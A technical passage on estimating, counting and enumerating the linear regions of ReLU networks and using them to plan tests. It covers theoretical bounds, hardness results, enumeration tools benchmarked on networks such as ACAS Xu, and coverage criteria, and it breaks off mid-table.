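Folding needs carefully coordinated weights. Matus Telgarsky constructed a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 neurons. When Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the linear regions disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a sufficiently small change never lowers the number of regions, since each region has positive volume. The two findings are consistent, because when thousands of regions share a short interval, only very small changes may preserve them all.

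Along a line through the input space, a neuron adds a border each time its pre-activation crosses zero. Repeated crossings require the pre-activation to swing back and forth around zero, which takes steep slopes or a well-chosen bias. In an ordinary network, with moderate slopes and random biases, each neuron crosses zero about once, whatever its layer, so a line passes through roughly N regions, where N is the number of neurons. With d inputs, the borders of d neurons typically meet at isolated points, which are the corners of regions. There are about N^d/d! ways to choose d neurons, so if each choice produces about one corner, the number of regions is also about N^d/d!, as in a one-layer network.

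The theorem of Hanin and Rolnick is more cautious. It concerns the average number of activation regions in a cube C, provided that the cube is large enough:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{regions in } C]}{\operatorname{vol}(C)} \le \begin{cases} (TN)^d / d! & \text{if } N \ge d \\ 2^N & \text{if } N \le d \end{cases}$$

The theorem assumes that the weights and biases are random and drawn from continuous distributions. The biases must still have continuous distributions when all the other parameters are fixed. The theorem also assumes that no two connections share a weight, and it requires bounds on how steeply the neurons' values change with the input and on how densely the biases concentrate around any value. The constant T depends on these two bounds.

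T matters a great deal because the formula raises it to the power d. T includes a factor of 16 from the proof, which alone multiplies the bound by about a million for five inputs. In the experiments, the biases start with a standard deviation of 0.001, so their density peaks near 400, which increases T further. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee at most N^d/d! regions.

Hanin and Rolnick's estimate of the number of regions in the whole input space is a heuristic. Under the usual random initialisation, the borders have the same average steepness in every layer, so they expect a deep network to have as many regions as a one-layer network with the same number of neurons, N. Multiplying all biases by the same positive number shrinks or enlarges the whole pattern of regions, which changes their density but not their number.

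For one input, newer proofs confirm the heuristic. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, prove that in very wide random networks each neuron contributes one breakpoint on average, which makes about N + 1 regions on the whole line. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, start from networks of finite width and find how the breakpoints are distributed. With a standard deviation of 1 for the biases and the usual scaling of the weights, the expected number of breakpoints from one neuron of layer ℓ between −1 and 1 approaches

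$$\frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\sqrt{\frac{2}{\ell}}$$

Between −1 and 1, the expected number of switches per neuron is 0.61 in the first layer, 0.50 in the second and 0.44 in the third, because neurons in later layers tend to switch farther from zero. Three layers of 100 neurons should therefore make about 155 regions in that interval, roughly half of the 301 expected on the whole line.

For networks with two or more inputs, Özkan and Hirsch instead calculate the expected total area of the borders between regions. This area doesn't determine the number of regions, so there is still no comparable formula for five inputs.

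### Does training change the number?

The assumptions about slopes and biases are plausible at the start of training but may not hold later, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions as training progressed. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions along lines from the origin through training images. The count started very close to N, fell slightly early in training, and then recovered, staying near N throughout. On planes through the origin and two training images, the count started near N²/2 and changed in the same way.

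They also tried to produce more regions by making the network memorise. A network with three layers of 32 neurons learned MNIST with partly random labels, and the number of regions along lines rose only slightly. The same architecture then learned random labels for random points in the plane. This network had only two inputs, so the count covered its whole input space. The count started near the heuristic's prediction of 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Memorising more points raised it, but it stayed within a small factor of its starting value. Different learning rates and initial weight scales didn't produce exponential growth either.

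Based on these experiments, N^d/d! is a reasonable estimate for planning tests of networks with two inputs. For five inputs, it is an extrapolation and could be substantially too high or too low.

The total number of regions can also stay stable while the regions move. On the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, Özkan and Hirsch counted how often neurons switched along segments between pairs of examples. Training reduced the count between examples of the same class and increased it between examples of different classes. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) reports experiments in which the number of occupied patterns after training is much lower than the estimate for random weights. In a one-layer network in general position, training doesn't change the total number of regions, so the lower number means that the data fall into fewer of them.

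### Estimates for 300 neurons and five inputs

The following figures show how much the choice of estimate matters. The deep network in the table has three layers of 100 neurons.

| Estimate | Number of regions |
|---|---|
| All patterns, 2³⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Upper bound for the deep network | 5 × 10²³ |
| Lower bound on the deep network's maximum | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| One layer of 300 in general position, exact | 19,918,128,986 |
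| Typical network, N^d/d! | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

The best possible folding gives the deep network at least 60 billion times as many regions as the heuristic predicts. A tester is unlikely to encounter such a network by chance, but can't rule it out from the architecture alone.

Testing 20 billion regions would take 120 billion runs of the network, because determining an affine function of five inputs takes six tests per region. Finding the facets would take 300 linear programs per region, or 6 trillion in total. With 50 neurons in one layer and still five inputs, there are only 2,369,936 regions. Keeping 300 neurons but reducing the inputs from five to two leaves 45,151.

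### Why the estimate fails for images

If an MNIST classifier has 784 inputs and a first layer of 256 neurons with linearly independent weight vectors, all 2²⁵⁶ activation patterns of that layer occur, about 10⁷⁷. Random weight vectors are linearly independent with probability 1. Because of this independence, the equation Wx + b = z has a solution x for every z, so every combination of signs occurs for some input. Later layers can split the resulting regions but can't merge their patterns.

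The "surprisingly few" activation patterns in the title of Hanin and Rolnick's paper are few compared with the exponential growth that depth could in theory produce. For N = 10,000 neurons and d = 784 inputs, the formula N^d/d! gives about 10¹²⁰⁵, far below the trivial upper bound of 2^N, which is about 10³⁰¹⁰. Both numbers are far too large for running one test per region. With fewer than about 2,400 neurons, 2^N is the better estimate. Up to 784 neurons, a single layer in general position reaches 2^N exactly, and from there to about 2,400 the formula gives more than 2^N.

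The argument for 2²⁵⁶ allows inputs of any size, but pixels usually range from 0 to 1. Limiting the range can stop neurons from switching. Over this range, a first-layer neuron's lowest possible value before the ReLU is its bias plus the sum of its negative weights, and its highest is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights. If both have the same sign, the neuron never switches. Otherwise it is unstable, meaning it can be either on or off within the set of inputs under analysis. Only unstable neurons increase the number of possible patterns. In the three-neuron example, limiting both inputs to between 0 and 1 leaves only h₃ unstable, and two of the seven regions remain.

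For an image network, restricting pixels to values between 0 and 1 may not rule out any activation patterns. Suppose there is an image, with every pixel strictly between 0 and 1, at which all 256 neurons receive an input of exactly zero. Because the weight vectors are linearly independent, tiny changes to this image can make each neuron's input positive or negative separately, so all 2²⁵⁶ patterns occur near it.

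The conditions on such an image are linear, so a single linear program with 784 variables can find one or rule it out. For normally distributed weights and zero biases, one almost certainly exists. By Wendel's theorem on random vectors, the probability equals the chance of at most 527 heads in 783 tosses of a fair coin. For a trained network, the tester has to run the linear program. If it fails for all 256 neurons together, it may still succeed for some of them. Finding such an image for any k neurons proves that at least 2^k regions lie within the pixel range, which is over a trillion for k = 40.

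### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks share weights, so their hyperplanes usually aren't in general position, and the one-layer formula overestimates the number of regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact maximum for one convolutional layer and shows that it is also the average for random weights.

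Their smallest example has three inputs in a row and filters that each cover two neighbouring inputs. Each filter fits in two positions, so eight filters make 16 neurons. A fully connected layer of that size would have 697 regions, but the convolutional layer has 585. Neurons in the left position don't depend on the third input, so their borders are all parallel to its axis and no three of them meet in a single point. The same is true of neurons in the right position and the first input. Each position has 56 possible sets of three neurons, so the convolutional layer has 112 fewer corners than the fully connected layer, and therefore 112 fewer regions.

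The reduction is too small to help with images. A 3 by 3 filter has 676 positions in a 28 by 28 pixel image. Its shifted copies are linearly independent, so one filter alone produces 2⁶⁷⁶ patterns over the whole input space, about 10²⁰³.

Xiong and colleagues have only upper and lower bounds for networks with several convolutional layers, and these can be far apart. In a network with four inputs, two filters in the first layer and eight in the second, the maximum number of regions lies between 4,680 and 819,115. Sampling two billion random inputs found 4,822 regions. Their results exclude pooling and zero-padding, both common in practice. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks, because these share weights. Hanin and Rolnick believe a similar result holds but have not checked the details.

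### Counting the regions of a particular network

An estimate from the architecture applies to every network with that architecture, not specifically to the one being tested. Counting the regions of a particular network exactly is hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. An efficient method for a #P-hard problem could also be used to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

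The one-layer formula is quick to evaluate, but it requires general position, which the hard cases violate. For example, with three inputs and the neurons max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₃) and max(0, x₁ − x₃), the formula gives eight regions, but there are only six, one for each order of three different numbers. Neurons that compare pairs of inputs can represent any graph, with an input for each node and a neuron for each edge. The number of regions is then the number of ways to direct the edges without creating a cycle, which is #P-hard to compute. Random weights satisfy general position, but pruning or coarse rounding can break it.

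Deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Stargalla and colleagues start from a logical formula with true-or-false variables and build a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network outputs zero everywhere except in small cubes around the inputs that satisfy the formula, so it has more than one linear region only if the formula can be satisfied. A fast algorithm for telling one region from several would therefore also solve satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. For the same reason, it is hard to decide whether two such networks compute the same function, which a developer may want to check after compressing a network.

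Approximating the number of linear regions is also hard. With three hidden layers, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate better than a fraction 1/(2^d + 1) of the true number. With two hidden layers, the proven limit is weaker but still almost exponential in d. Unlike the result for one hidden layer, these results concern only linear regions. Activation regions can be counted using little memory by checking whether each of the 2^N patterns occurs, but with 300 neurons there are far too many patterns to check.

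All these proofs concern the worst case and use networks built to be difficult. The difficulty also depends on the number of inputs growing. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the upper bounds grow only as a power of the layer width. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster methods for networks trained by gradient descent, since there is evidence that these networks have fewer regions, which may make the regions easier to count.

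## Listing the regions: algorithms and measured counts

For a network with 300 neurons and five inputs, the estimates above range from 2 × 10¹⁰ regions to an upper bound of 5 × 10²³. To count a particular network's regions and test them one by one, the tester has to list them.

### Breadth-first search across facets

The tester starts at any input, computes the facets of the region containing it, and puts the patterns of the neighbouring regions into a queue. The tester then takes the next pattern from the queue, adds the patterns of any neighbours not yet found, and repeats this until the queue is empty.

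In the three-neuron example, a search from 111 finds three facets and queues 011, 101 and 110. Region 011 then leads to 010, 101 to 100, and 010 to 000. The remaining facets lead only to patterns already found, so the search stops with all seven regions after 21 linear programs, three per region. In exact arithmetic, the search can't miss a region, because almost every straight line between two regions passes from neighbour to neighbour through facets.

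*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) describes a tool that works this way and returns each region's inequalities and affine function. Gaines and Bi's tool, Relucent, also records which regions touch, so it returns a graph of neighbouring regions. RPM handles duplicated neurons, which Gaines and Bi's facet test does not. It first deletes duplicate inequalities, and when it crosses a facet, it switches every neuron whose border coincides with that facet.

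Most of the computation goes into solving linear programs, up to one per neuron in every region. RPM avoids many of them by first enclosing the region in a box. If every point in the box strictly satisfies an inequality, that inequality can't form a facet of the region. Vincent and Schwager report that this check can remove as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities.

Memory is less of a problem. After processing a region, the search can write the region's inequalities to disk and keep only the pattern, which takes 38 bytes for 300 neurons.

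The search also produces results as soon as it finds the first region. Vincent and Schwager tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Under one safety property, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For two networks that violate this property, RPM found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while an exact method that works layer by layer took 5 to 7 seconds. For two networks that satisfy it, RPM had to finish the search and took about twice as long as the other method.

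### Why regions have few neighbours

Gaines and Bi prove that a network's regions have at most 2d facets on average, however many neurons and layers the network has, provided that no borders coincide. A single region of a 300-neuron network could in principle have 300 facets.

Let R be the number of regions and F the number of facets. Each facet lies between two regions, so the average region has 2F/R facets, and the claim is equivalent to F ≤ dR. The proof adds the neurons one at a time, layer by layer. Suppose the border of a new neuron consists of r flat pieces and crosses older facets in s places.

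- Each piece cuts one region in two, so R grows by r.
- Each piece is a new facet, and each crossing cuts an old facet in two, so F grows by r + s.
- The new border is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions that the older borders divide into r regions with s facets. If the claim already holds in d − 1 dimensions, then s ≤ (d − 1)r.

F therefore grows by at most r + (d − 1)r = dr, which is d times the growth of R. With no neurons, F is 0 and R is 1, so F never exceeds dR.

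When we add the neuron y to the three-neuron example, its border has six pieces and crosses older borders in four places. This increases the number of regions from 7 to 13 and the number of facets from 9 to 19, so the average region has 38/13 ≈ 2.9 neighbours, below the limit of 4.

In Gaines and Bi's experiments with five inputs, regions had an average of 9.02 non-redundant inequalities for one layer of 16 neurons and 9.80 for four such layers, close to the limit of 10. A search that tests all 64 neurons of the four-layer network therefore uses more than five sixths of its linear programs on redundant inequalities. Gaines and Bi estimate that about 71 boundary crossings are enough to get from any region of this network to any other, although it has millions of regions.

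### Layer-by-layer subdivision

Another way to list the regions is to start with the whole input domain and divide it one neuron at a time. The tester solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest values the first neuron can receive in the domain. If these have opposite signs, the neuron's border cuts the domain in two. The tester then checks the next neuron on each piece. Within a piece, even the border of a neuron in a later layer is flat.

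In the example, h₁ cuts the plane into two pieces, h₂ raises the number to four, h₃ to seven and y to 13. The result lists each pattern with its inequalities, but not which regions are neighbours.

The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces at each stage and the number of neurons still to check on them. Vincent and Schwager point out that a method that finishes each layer before starting the next has to keep all the intermediate pieces in memory, and that it leaves no usable result if it runs out.

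*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) combines subdivision with the facet search. Its program, built to prove that control systems are stable, first searches across facets using only the first layer's neurons. It then searches each region it finds, as a separate task, for the pieces that the second layer makes there, and so on down to the last layer. Pieces of different parent regions never overlap, so 64 processor cores can work on them without sharing a list of visited patterns.

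Hyperlyve also avoids solving a linear program for each neuron. After crossing a facet, it solves one linear program to find the largest ball that fits inside the new region. It discards the region if the ball's radius is below a small tolerance, so it can miss extremely thin regions. Otherwise it passes the inequalities to Quickhull, a standard geometric algorithm that returns all the facets and corners at once. Quickhull is fast with few inputs, but its worst-case running time for m inequalities and d inputs grows like m to the power k, where k is d/2 rounded down. Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to become the better choice as the number of inputs rises.

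### Counting by mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe a ReLU neuron that receives g, the tester introduces a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and splits g into a positive and a negative part:

$$g = h^+ - h^-, \qquad 0 \le h^+ \le Ma, \qquad 0 \le h^- \le M(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

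The output of the neuron is h⁺. The constant M must be at least as large as any value the neuron can receive, so the method only works on a bounded input domain. Each combination of zeros and ones for which the program has a solution is a possible activation pattern, and the solver can list them all. Exactly on a border, a could be either 0 or 1, which can produce spurious patterns. Serra and colleagues, who count regions this way, avoid these by requiring the input to every active neuron to be strictly positive.

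The solver fixes a few neurons at a time and drops a group of patterns as soon as it finds that no input produces any of them. Its work therefore depends mainly on the number of unstable neurons, the number of patterns that occur, and how closely M fits the real range of values, and much less on the number of inputs. Serra and colleagues could apply the method to MNIST classifiers with 784 inputs because these had only about 20 hidden neurons. The method returns a list or count of patterns, so the tester still has to compute the facets of each region separately.

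### Counts over the whole input space

Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points, then listed all the networks' regions without limiting the inputs. The table gives the average number of regions for networks with five inputs and layers of 16 neurons, next to the exact number for a single layer with as many neurons in total.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Regions found, average | Single layer of the same size |
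|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 32 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| 3 | 48 | 1,780,000 | 1,925,357 |
| 4 | 64 | 5,030,000 | 8,303,633 |

The one-layer formula therefore gives a fair estimate for these trained networks, even with five inputs. The estimate is 10% too low for two layers and 65% too high for four. It is less accurate when the layers are narrow. Networks with four layers of four neurons had 1,207 regions on average, compared with 6,885 for one layer of 16. The standard deviation for the four-layer networks was almost as large as their average, so a tester can't rely on the estimate for a single narrow network.

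The largest networks took up to 12 hours on 32 processors. Gaines and Bi stopped the search at 8 million regions for two other networks. One of these predicts California house prices from eight inputs and has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. If its borders are in general position, the formula gives 1.53 trillion regions, so the search covered about one in 190,000. Because a breadth-first search spreads outwards, the 8 million regions form one connected patch around the starting point and are not a random sample.

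The other unfinished search was on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, though Gaines and Bi did complete one on MNIST. In both cases they cut the network in two and searched only the second part, which receives 10 internal features for CIFAR10 and 5 for MNIST. The regions therefore divide the space of those features, not the space of images.

### Counts over a bounded domain

The fastest published results come from the benchmark that Yarbrough and colleagues released in November 2026. They ran Hyperlyve, RPM and Relucent on a 64-core AMD EPYC 7763 processor with up to 128 GB of memory and stopped each run after an hour. Several of the networks come from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. These are six of the eight:

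| Network | Inputs | Neurons | Regions | Hyperlyve | RPM | Relucent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 4.6 s | 2.7 s | 105.2 s |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 77.6 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 5.2 s | 97.2 s | 71.5 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 8.0 s | 350.2 s | 1,212.3 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 4.6 s | 3.8 s | 36.5 s |
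| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940.2 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |

Hyperlyve takes at least 4.6 seconds on every network in the benchmark, so RPM is faster on the networks with the fewest regions. On ACAS Xu, Hyperlyve is 44 times as fast as RPM and 152 times as fast as Relucent. RPM also returned wrong results for two other networks in which many borders meet at one point.

All these counts cover a bounded domain, but Yarbrough and colleagues don't give its limits for the networks in the table. The number of regions depends heavily on those limits. The estimate for ACAS Xu over the whole input space is about 20 billion regions, 500,000 times the number Hyperlyve found. For LunarLander, a controller for a simulated spacecraft, the formula N^d/d! gives 1.8 trillion regions, while the bounded domain contains 734. To reuse such a figure, a tester has to repeat the count over the input range in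 the requirement.

The estimate can also be too low. A single layer of 48 neurons would divide the whole three-dimensional space into 18,473 regions, but the trained Stanford Bunny network, which also has 48 neurons, has 31,168 in a bounded part of that space.

TaxiNet steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images, but the network in the benchmark has only two inputs, so its count doesn't show that listing works for image networks. In an earlier study of a related TaxiNet system, Vincent and Schwager got down to two inputs by joining three networks into one. The first turns the aircraft's sideways position and heading into a small camera image, the second computes a rudder angle from the image, and the third predicts the next position and heading. The regions of the combined network therefore divide positions and headings, not pixels. RPM found 93,298 regions in 44 hours on a desktop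 computer, covering positions up to 5 metres to either side of the centreline and headings up to 15 degrees either way.

This approach is useful to a tester because the classes have a physical meaning and the domain follows from the width of the runway. Its weakness is that the first network generates only the images it has learned to produce, so listing every region doesn't test how the controller reacts to a shadow or a puddle missing from those images.

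Hyperlyve listed about 6,800 regions a second on Rejoin, an aerospace controller trained by reinforcement learning. At that speed, listing a trillion regions would take nearly five years, and listing all the regions of the house-price network would take about seven.

### Lines, slices and local searches

When a tester cannot list every region, they can still get exact results for part of the input space. A line segment takes the least computation. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts with the whole segment as one interval and goes through the network layer by layer. Within an interval, the value a neuron receives changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. The method splits the interval at any such crossing and passes the shorter intervals to the next layer.

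In the example network with y, the segment along x₂ = 0.6 from x₁ = −1 to x₁ = 2 passes through four of the 13 regions, because h₁ switches at x₁ = 0, h₃ switches at 0.4, and y switches off at 1. For a typical network with N neurons, a line crosses roughly N regions, so listing them takes very little time even for images. This method misses regions that the line doesn't cross, but it suits a tester who wants to know what happens between two particular inputs, such as the same scene by day and by night.

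To see more, the tester can take a two-dimensional slice, either by fixing all but two input variables or by choosing a plane through three input points, and compute every region on it. SplineCam does this for image networks. *SyReNN*, another tool for exact slices, computed the decision boundaries of an ACAS Xu network on a plane through its five-dimensional input space. This revealed an area behind the aircraft where the network can recommend a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left. Sampling individual points could easily have missed this area.

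Because activation regions are convex, a plane meets each of them in at most one piece, so the number of patterns on a slice is a lower bound on the number in the whole network. Two regions that share an edge on the slice are normally neighbours in the full space too, but most of a region's neighbours in 784 dimensions lie off the plane.

The tester can also search in all dimensions but stay near one input, by adding the sides of a small box around that input to the inequalities. In a box that reaches 0.15 in each direction from (0.8, 0.6), only y can switch, so there are two regions. If the network has few inputs, the tester can match the box to a measurement tolerance and list every region inside it. With many inputs, even a tiny box can contain too many regions to list if the borders of many neurons pass through it.

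### Lower limits from random conditions

Running random inputs through the network and collecting their patterns is easy, but it mostly finds large regions. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that uniform sampling becomes exponentially less efficient at finding small regions as the number of inputs grows.

Serra and Ramalingam (2020), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, sample the patterns instead of the inputs, so a region's size doesn't affect its chance of being sampled. They add random parity conditions to the mixed-integer program. Each condition applies to a random subset of about half the neurons and requires the number that are on to be even or odd, depending on a coin toss. A given pattern satisfies each condition with probability 1/2, so r conditions leave on average 1/2^r of the patterns.

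If a network had fewer than 2¹⁸ (262,144) patterns, the chance that any of them satisfied 20 random conditions would be less than one in four. If the solver finds such a pattern in each of ten independent trials, the tester can conclude that the network has at least 2¹⁸ patterns, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The solver has to find only one pattern per trial. Serra and Ramalingam report that their method is much faster than exact counting and reaches similar orders of magnitude.

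For test planning, such a lower limit is mainly useful for showing that a network has too many regions to list. A low value doesn't mean the network has few regions, and the limit doesn't provide a list of them.

### How training changes the count

Two studies from 2026 show how far the count can move when the architecture stays the same. Qi and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons on random points with random labels, and listed all regions in the square from −1 to 1. Before training there were about 1,151. The counts after 50,000 passes through the data depended heavily on the number of points:

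| Training points | Regions after training |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 |

With 10,000 points, the network failed to form a useful decision boundary. Qi and colleagues interpret the drop in regions as a response to a task that has become too complex. More points also mean more training steps per pass, which could have caused the drop instead, but their figures are evidence against this. With batches of 32, the network with 10,000 points already had only 44 regions after 1,000 passes, or about 313,000 steps. That is slightly fewer steps than the network with 200 points had taken by the end of training.

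The results for up to 2,000 points agree with Hanin and Rolnick's finding that memorising changes the count only by a small factor. The count collapses where the network fails to memorise the points, so a very low count on a trained network can be a sign of failed training. With three inputs, the same architecture started at about 12,657 regions in the cube from −1 to 1. After 100 passes, it had 12,209 regions with 10,000 points and 6,163 with 100,000. This decline was much milder than the collapse, and the training run was much shorter.

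The training method also affects the number of regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained the same image encoder in seven ways and used SplineCam to count regions on a plane through three images. On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, an ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions, while an encoder trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, had 8,080. On MNIST, the counts were 12,817 and 4,297.

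Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised methods reach comparable accuracy with far fewer regions, but SimCLR's accuracy was 4 to 5 percentage points lower on both datasets. MoCo, another self-supervised method, had more than twice as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST and was much less accurate. All the counts come from a single kind of slice near the data. They do show that the number of regions can differ by a factor of almost ten between two networks with the same encoder. A region count therefore applies only to one set of trained weights, and the tester has to count again after retraining.

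### Which networks a tester can list today

At Hyperlyve's speed on Rejoin, a 64-core machine lists about 24 million regions in an hour and nearly 600 million in a day. If the network has about as many regions as the one-layer formula predicts, a day is enough to cover the whole input space for roughly these sizes:

| Inputs | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 8 | 50 |
| 10 | 37 |

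The speed will vary with the number of inputs and the width of the layers, so these sizes are only a guide. Limiting the inputs to the range in the requirement can make it possible to list the regions of much larger networks, as it did for ACAS Xu and Rejoin, but there is no reliable way to predict how much it will help. LunarLander and Rejoin both have eight inputs and two hidden layers, and Rejoin has four times as many neurons but almost 8,700 times as many regions in its domain. In practice, a tester can set the input range, start the search with a time limit and see whether the queue empties.

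More computers extend these limits only a little. The tasks in Hyperlyve are independent, so a hundred machines could list a trillion regions in about 17 days. But with five inputs, a network needs only about 2.5 times as many neurons to have a hundred times as many regions. No number of machines could list the MNIST classifier's roughly 10⁷⁷ first-layer patterns.

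## Choosing test inputs from regions and measuring coverage

A tester with a list of regions still has to choose inputs from them and decide what a passing test implies for the rest of its region. That depends mainly on whether the requirement is a formula, a limit on the output, or only a set of examples labelled by people.

### What tests inside one region establish

Since d + 1 well-spread tests determine an affine function of d inputs, a region of a two-input network needs three points that don't lie on one line. In the example network with output y, three points in the trapezoid around (0.8, 0.6) are enough. The output is 0.2 at (0.8, 0.6), 0.3 at (0.7, 0.6) and 0.1 at (0.8, 0.7), and these values determine y = 1.6 − x₁ − x₂.

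A tester who has the weights already knows this formula, and so learns nothing new about the trained network from the three runs. The runs are useful for checking a copy of the network, such as one an engineer has converted to run on a car's processor. If the copy is also affine on the region and matches the formula at the three points, it matches everywhere in the region. If the requirement is an affine formula, as in the parcel tariff, the tester can compare its coefficients with the network's.

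Many requirements only limit the output. Suppose y must not exceed 0.5. The input (0.8, 0.6) gives y = 0.2 and passes, but y is 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.6 at the four corners of the trapezoid, so the requirement fails at two of them. Checking the corners is enough because every point of a bounded region is a weighted average of its corners, and the value of an affine function at that point is the same weighted average of its corner values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the limit were 0.6, the four corner checks would prove the requirement for the whole region.

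Checking every corner becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since even a box with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. A linear program avoids this by maximising Ax + c under the region's inequalities. It also works for unbounded regions, where the output can grow without limit even though it is acceptable at every corner.

The same method handles the collision-avoidance property from the previous section. An ACAS Xu network chooses among five advisories by comparing their scores, so it chooses "clear of conflict" when that advisory's score is better than the other four. The tester adds these four linear inequalities to those of the region and solves one linear program to determine whether any input satisfies them all.

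When human labels define the correct answer, no finite number of correctly classified images from a region guarantees that the network will classify the next one correctly. The affine function describes how the network's scores vary across the region, but nothing describes how the correct label varies.

Researchers often use a substitute oracle. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines a version in which a new input passes if it is close to a correctly labelled input and the network gives both the same label. A close input that gets a different label is an adversarial example, because the change is small enough that the correct label should stay the same. If "close" means that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount, this requirement is linear too. Solving one linear program per competing label then shows whether the network gives any of those labels to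 an input in the part of the region within that distance. The result depends on the assumption that the correct label is constant there, and it doesn't cover inputs far from any labelled example.

### What the tests cost

Six tests in each of the 39,835 regions found for ACAS Xu make 239,010 tests. One run of the network takes about 13,000 multiplications, so a computer can produce all the outputs in seconds. But an expert who needed one minute to judge each output would take almost 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The plan is feasible if software can supply the correct answers.

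For images, testing even one region takes many tests. At 785 tests per region, the 10,000 labelled test images of MNIST would be enough for only 12 regions, even if they happened to lie in the right places.

### Border tests

The domain-testing strategy for ordinary programs with d inputs puts d tests on each border and one just beside it. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so each facet would need six tests. Regions over a whole five-dimensional input space have at most ten facets on average. If the same is true of the regions of ACAS Xu, there are at most about 199,000 facets, since two regions share each one, and testing them all would take at most about 1.2 million runs. A computer can manage that many, but most of them would reveal nothing about the network's decisions.

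To see why, suppose the three-neuron network without y accepts an input when f is above 0.4. The decision changes where f = 0.4, along the former border of y. This boundary crosses the nine facets at four points but contains none of them. Everywhere else on a facet, f differs from 0.4, and because the network is continuous, a small enough step across the facet doesn't change the decision.

The same is true of most classifiers, because a facet marks where a hidden neuron switches, while the decision changes where the two highest scores are equal. In the network with y, the border of y is the decision boundary if y > 0 means "accept", but even there only six of the 19 facets are part of it.

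For a classifier, border tests belong at the decision boundary. Inside a region, two class scores are equal along a hyperplane, and a linear program can determine whether that hyperplane passes through the region. In region 111, where f = 2 − x₁ − x₂, the decision changes at f = 0.4, which is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.6. The tester can run (0.75, 0.75), which the network accepts with f = 0.5, and (0.85, 0.85), which it rejects with f = 0.3, then check against the oracle whether the answer should change between them.

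Tests at facets are useful when a requirement contains a limit at which the slope should change. In the parcel network, a facet at 3 kg instead of 2 kg is a fault, which the tester finds by comparing the facet with the tariff.

### From full pattern coverage to neuron pairs

When there are too many regions to test one by one, the tester can set a coarser goal using a coverage criterion, which is a rule for which parts of a program or network a test set must exercise. For example, statement coverage requires tests to execute every statement of a program, and path coverage requires them to follow every path.

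Path coverage corresponds to one test per activation pattern. Sun and colleagues call this safety coverage and define it as the share of patterns that at least one test input produces. They call each set of inputs that share a pattern a hyper-rectangle, a term from earlier work that divided the input space into boxes, but these activation regions are general polyhedra, like the trapezoid above. Reaching 100% coverage is NP-hard, and even calculating the percentage requires the total number of patterns, which a tester of a large network doesn't have.

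Sun and colleagues look for a compromise in modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which guidance for aircraft software uses for the most critical applications. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In one of their examples, the decision is "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Its three conditions allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough. In the first test, only c ≠ 4 is true, and the decision is false. In the second, a > 3 is also true, and in the third, b = 0 is true instead of a > 3. The decision is true in both. The fourth test differs from the third only in that c ≠ 4 is false, which makes the decision false.

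The adaptation to networks treats each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. For every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, sign-sign coverage requires two test inputs between which both neurons switch between active and inactive, while all other neurons in the earlier layer stay as they are. All remaining neurons are unconstrained, so each requirement fixes only part of an activation pattern.

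The example network with y has three such pairs, and four inputs cover them:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | on | on | on | on |
| (−0.2, 2.2) | off | on | on | off |
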